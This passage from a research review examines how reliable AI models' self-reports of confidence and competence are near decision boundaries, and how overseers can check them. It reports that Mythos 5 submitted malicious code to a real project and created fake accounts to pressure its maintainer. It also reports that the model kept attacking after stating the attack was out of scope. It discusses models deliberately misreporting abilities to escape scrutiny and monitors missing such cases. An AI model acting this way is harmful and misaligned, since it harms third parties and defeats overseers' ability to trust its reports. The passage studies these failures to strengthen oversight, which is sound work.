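The subtracted term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so stating the true chance of being right earns the highest average score. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70 per cent confidence, and 0.40 if it claims certainty. The *p*² term rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence.

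Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers given with similar confidence. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new reward lowered calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. On six other sets of questions, it lowered calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68.

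The reward therefore increased sensitivity and corrected overconfidence. But an AUROC of 0.69 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.7, so the margin is still wide. Some of the sensitivity may come from reading the prompt. The researchers had removed relevant paragraphs from many of the training questions, and a model can learn to lower its confidence when evidence is missing without using any information about its internal states.

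Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, later used the same reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. During training, calibration error fell, but AUROC, the measure of sensitivity, did not rise. Before training, the model stated less than 50 per cent confidence in fewer than 5 per cent of its answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce values that a model sometimes produces, so the model's stated confidence mostly moved between a few high values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

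Wang and colleagues therefore added a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect). They then balanced the examples so that the model trained equally on high and low confidence values.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
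|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning on target confidences | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Calibration reward | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning, then calibration reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Outside mathematics, fine-tuning alone nearly halved the calibration error but made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, a decline that measuring only calibration would have missed. With both training stages, d′ rose from about 0.8 to 1.5 on mathematics but only from about 0.6 to 0.8 on other questions, so the margin narrowed mainly on the kind of problem the model had practised.

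### New thresholds and new questions

Overseers may also want to set the confidence threshold when they use a model. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 60, 75 and 90 per cent in the prompt and tested it at 65 and 85 per cent. Raising the threshold from 65 to 85 per cent lowered coverage by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a control version whose training reward ignored the stated threshold.

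On a fixed panel of 200 TriviaQA questions, coverage stayed between 24.5 and 30.8 per cent at every threshold from 60 to 95 per cent, including the thresholds used in training, so the unfamiliar thresholds were not the cause.

The problem may come from the reward, which was the same score, based on the threshold τ, that Terven and colleagues used to judge the models' decisions. The training algorithm samples several responses to a question and compares their rewards. The rewards for right and wrong answers differ by exactly 1 whatever the threshold, so Terven and colleagues point out that the model learns nothing about the threshold from a group of responses with no abstentions.

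*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same reward also failed when used throughout training. Results improved when training started with a penalty of τ/(1 − τ) for wrong answers, which grows steeply with the threshold τ, and moved gradually to the gentler version. The researchers also dropped a common normalisation step that hides the size of the penalty. Their 4-billion-parameter model then abstained on about 19 per cent of questions at a target of 10 per cent and 49 per cent at a target of 90 per cent. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the higher target.

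Training can therefore teach a model to move its criterion on request, but this doesn't help much where its sensitivity is poor. On a set of obscure factual questions, the model's accuracy fell short of the targets by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a version trained only to answer correctly. The model's overall score was less negative because it answered fewer questions, but the answers it did give were hardly more accurate.

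Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge Qwen3-14B's answers, using only TriviaQA for training and calibration. Its sensitivity carried over to another dataset, NQ-Open. The selector's AUROC was 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.79 on NQ-Open, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for the original model's judgements.

The selector's boundary did not transfer reliably to other datasets. At a threshold of 65 per cent, no more than 35 per cent of the released answers should be wrong, but 16 per cent were wrong on TriviaQA and 46 per cent on NQ-Open. Grading errors explain some of the NQ-Open figure, since a hand check of a small sample found 19 correct answers that the software had marked wrong. Even so, an overseer would have to recalibrate the selector for each new kind of question.

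The largest separation between solvable and unsolvable problems comes from mathematics. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained Qwen3-4B with prompts that ranged from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". Simpler training methods sometimes produced a model that always abstained, so the researchers used an objective that keeps pushing the model to solve problems. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious prompt cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent of problems, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

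Assuming the model answered every problem under the boldest prompt, it still gave about 85 per cent of its right answers and 11 per cent of its wrong ones under the cautious prompt, which is a d′ of about 2.3. But many AIME problems are probably far too hard for a model this small, so the result may depend little on how well it judges borderline problems.

### Why some margin remains

Training cannot remove the margin while the reading is noisy, because some states will always be too close to the boundary to report reliably. But the margin is proportional to *σ*, and the argument holds for any *σ* greater than zero, so the margin could be too narrow to matter in practice.

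One way to reduce the noise is to average several reports. If their noise is independent, four reports halve the margin and a hundred cut it to a tenth. If a share *ρ* of the noise variance is common to all *n* reports, averaging reduces the standard deviation only to

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

When *ρ* is one half, even an unlimited number of reports narrows the margin by only 29 per cent. Damani and colleagues averaged the confidence from several separate analyses of the same answer and found only a modest improvement, because the analyses mostly agreed. Most of the error in such reports therefore seems to be shared, so repeating the question won't remove it.

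The information in the activations also limits how narrow the margin can be. For a fixed network, no report of an injection can be more sensitive than the ideal detector, whose d′ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Fine-tuning can change this limit because it changes the network. The format of the report can add another limit. He and colleagues found that a model trained with the calibration reward stated its confidence only in tenths, so it could not have expressed the difference between 81 and 84 per cent even if it had detected one.

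## How far overseers can rely on self-reports in borderline cases

An overseer, a person or program that checks what a model does, may see a higher share of borderline cases than a benchmark contains. If errors cluster in those cases, self-reports will be less reliable in use than on the benchmark.

### Why overseers might see more borderline cases

Overseers have little reason to ask a model about cases they can settle without it. If a program crashes as soon as it starts, they don't need to ask the model whether it works. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system that sorts cases in this way. A probe scores every conversation for signs that serious harm could follow. The system sends the conversations with scores closest to the median to a language model that uses more compute, and relies on the probe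 for the rest. For the same amount of compute, this combination could outperform either monitor alone.

The more compute-intensive monitor therefore gets the cases that are hardest for the probe to classify. But McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations from their test data. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and they discarded those it rated from 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. In use, the second monitor would receive many conversations like the ones they discarded.

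Many escalation rules also select uncertain cases. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent hands its work to a stronger model when it estimates that success is unlikely. *READY or Not* (2026) traces such rules to Chow's reject rule, an early result on when a classifier should decline to decide. But these rules don't always pick out borderline cases. An agent that escalates whenever success looks unlikely also escalates the tasks it would certainly fail. The median rule picks out borderline cases when half of the conversations are high-stakes, as in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets. If only one in a hundred is high-stakes, the median score belongs to an ordinary harmless conversation.

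Other rules select cases by signs of danger rather than by how close they are to a boundary. For example, after Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those.

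Training might also produce borderline cases. If it changes a model gradually, any state that crosses a boundary must be close to it at some point. This is a conjecture. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell from one Claude model to the next, but comparing finished models doesn't show how any state moved during training. Even if states do move gradually, as many could leave the area around the boundary as enter it. The argument is stronger for overseers who focus on what has changed since the last version. If two versions differ only slightly, the tasks on which the model has switched from "I can't" to "I can" will mostly be near the boundary.

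### One model, two error rates

Suppose a model's reports follow the noisy-threshold formula, so that the error rate at distance *d* is Φ(−*d*/*σ*). Let *u* be the distance in units of *σ*. If a benchmark's cases are spread evenly from 0 to 4*σ* from the boundary, the overall error rate is

¼ ∫₀⁴ Φ(−*u*) d*u* ≈ 0.10

If the overseer sees only the cases within 1*σ*, it is

∫₀¹ Φ(−*u*) d*u* ≈ 0.32

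The same model is wrong in 10 per cent of its reports on the benchmark but 32 per cent of those that reach the overseer. If the benchmark's designers removed the ambiguous cases, those within 1*σ*, the benchmark error rate would be 2.8 per cent, about an eleventh of the rate among reports that reach the overseer.

Overseers can't observe the true distance, but the effect doesn't depend on precise selection. If they select cases using an independent reading as noisy as the model's own, 23 per cent of the reports they see are wrong. If they select on the model's own reading, for example by referring cases where its confidence is close to the threshold, the figure is 32 per cent again.

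### Harmful actions in clear cases

Some serious failures are far from borderline. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise: to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

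In October 2026 AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated that run in a simulation. Agents on long tasks often replace their earlier history with a written summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code to clarify up to 16 points, such as that the maintainer was not among the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it directly about the attack.

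The number of clarifications roughly measures distance from the boundary between permitted and forbidden targets. Mythos 5's answers changed as clarifications were added, and after about four it said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its behaviour didn't change, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section reading "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

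The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did grew with distance from the boundary. In a margin-for-error failure, attacks would instead have been common while the evidence was ambiguous and rare once it was clear. Mythos 5's answers in the clear cases were mostly right, but they didn't control its actions. They were also judgements about the maintainer and the rules rather than reports on its own state. An overseer who relied on them to predict its behaviour would have been badly misled.

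Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack at all, although this may be partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested.

Mythos 5's answers also got worse as the attack went on. With all 16 clarifications in place, it said more often in later turns that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Claude Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in the 25 runs and judged that the evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the errors always favoured continuing the task. For example,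 Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. A model that answers accurately at the start of a task may therefore answer less accurately later.

These experiments cover only security exercises, and a model might act differently if it knew its surroundings were simulated. However, in the recreated runs, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated only 9 per cent of the time.

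Referring uncertain cases would not reliably catch this kind of failure. If the model reasons that the target is simulated, a monitor that relies on that reasoning will treat the case as clearly harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents for this reason.

### Deliberate misreporting

Deliberate misreporting differs from a margin-for-error failure, in which the model can't reliably detect which side of the boundary its state is on. A model that deliberately misreports has that information but reports something else. Moving its state further from the boundary wouldn't make its reports more accurate, and might make them less so. For instance, a model trying to hide an ability would have the most reason to misreport it when the ability was strong.

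Such a model could also avoid scrutiny by claiming to be certain, if overseers check further only the reports made with low confidence. To catch it, overseers need evidence that doesn't depend on its statements, such as records of its actions or readings from probes. The AISI analysis does not show that Mythos 5 was lying in this sense, because motivated reasoning can produce a false answer without an intention to deceive.

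### Measuring errors by distance

Overseers can look for these problems by plotting errors against distance from the borderline instead of averaging them. AISI's analysis used a similar design, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification. An average attack rate would not have shown that attacks continued no matter how clear the evidence became.

The cost depends on the kind of report:

- For abstention, testers need a correct answer to each question and many sampled answers from the model.
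- For competence claims, the model has to attempt each task repeatedly. Fifty tasks with 32 attempts each require 1,600 runs, and a run near the limit of a current model's ability can take hours.
- For introspective reports, injections make testing cheap, but the results apply only to states that researchers know how to create.

The curve can also mislead if its scale measures the wrong thing, such as how familiar a name is instead of the chance of a right answer. A plot of self-reports alone would not have revealed Mythos 5's attacks, because the model's reports were mostly right where the evidence was clear.

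### A band for independent checking

Once overseers know where errors cluster, they can set a referral band, a range around the boundary in which they accept the model's report only after an independent check. In the example above, overseers using a band of 1*σ* check a quarter of the cases and catch 79 per cent of the errors. With a band of 2*σ*, they check half and catch 98 per cent.

Widening the band can raise the overall error rate, because the checker also makes mistakes. Suppose the checker is wrong 10 per cent of the time at every distance. Beyond about 1.3*σ* from the boundary, the model is more reliable than the checker. The overall error rate is 4.6 per cent with a band of 1*σ*, 5.2 per cent with a band of 2*σ* and 10 per cent if the checker decides every case.

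*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) shows this drawback in practice. The paper's model was 92.7 per cent accurate alone, and the larger model that checked its least confident answers was 87.5 per cent accurate. Referring 10 per cent of answers to the larger model gave a combined accuracy of 93.4 per cent, which the paper does not claim as a real improvement, and referring half lowered accuracy to 87.7 per cent. A human checker may be better, but could also find borderline cases hard. *READY or Not* argues that developers should evaluate the review process as well as the model, because the share of cases referred doesn't show what happens to them afterwards.

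How much a band helps depends on the error pattern. The table assumes that cases are spread evenly out to 4*σ* on both sides of the boundary, and that a model with missing access answers yes at random half the time.

| Error pattern | Errors among all reports | Errors within 1*σ* | Errors beyond 1*σ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered errors | 10% | 32% | 2.8% |
| Boundary displaced by 2*σ* | 25% | 47% | 18% |
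| Missing access | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the boundary is displaced, nearly a fifth of the unchecked reports are wrong, and an overseer who checks only the referred cases would never find this out. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a system with a similar limitation. The system learns how accurate a model is at each level of confidence but gets human feedback only on the cases it refers. Checking a random sample of reports outside the band would help the overseer detect a displaced boundary. Among 100 such reports, we would expect about 3 errors if errors are clustered and 18 if the boundary is displaced by 2*σ*.

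The band also has different uses for the three kinds of report. For abstention, mistakes close to the threshold do little harm, so a band of 1*σ* catches 79 per cent of the wrong decisions but only about 52 per cent of the expected loss. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should prioritise errors by their likelihood, their impact and whether reviewers can do anything about them.

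For competence claims, the band has to allow for overconfidence. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks where it predicts 70 per cent success, overseers should centre the band on a predicted success rate of 70 per cent.

A margin-for-error band helps overseers least when a model denies that anything was injected into its internal states. The boundary is at an injection strength of zero, so even a true denial always falls inside the band. At most, a denial is evidence against injections strong enough for the model to have reported them.

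Letting a model decide which cases are too borderline to report on is risky. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) let a language model that checks agents' actions accept a stretch of work, reject it or defer the decision. Even among the stretches of length eight that it chose to decide, it rejected 75 per cent of those with nothing wrong, compared with 16 per cent at length one.

### Asking again in other words

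Overseers don't need to know the right answer to test whether a self-report changes when the question is reworded. They can look for conflicts between the answers to different wordings, as Faghih and colleagues did with factual questions, and refer any self-report that changes.

If each of five wordings adds independent noise, at least one report will disagree with the others in 84 per cent of cases that lie half a *σ* from the boundary, 58 per cent at 1*σ*, 11 per cent at 2*σ* and under 1 per cent at 3*σ*. The test therefore flags most of the cases closest to the boundary and few of the distant ones.

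Overseers could also make the changes progressively larger. Yu and colleagues paired each question with a lightly edited version and a more heavily edited one that kept all the light edits. The amount of editing needed to change a report gives a rough measure of how far the report was from switching.

Asking a question in five wordings takes about five times as much compute as asking it in one, and someone has to check that the wordings mean the same thing. Yu and colleagues had two language models screen all 4,200 of their sets of questions, and people reviewed 236 of those sets and had to replace only four. Checking a sample may therefore often be enough.

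Rewording a question locates the boundary in a model's reports, which may differ from the boundary in its internal state. If the reported boundary is displaced by 2*σ*, reports close to the true boundary will usually be stable across wordings, even though those just to one side of it are nearly always false. The test also misses errors and lies that a model repeats under every wording. One of the models that Ferrara tested always gave the same yes-or-no answer about changes to its activations, and a model that did so under every wording would pass the test. Ferrara concludes that overseers should validate self-reports against evidence from inside the model, not against more of the model's own statements.
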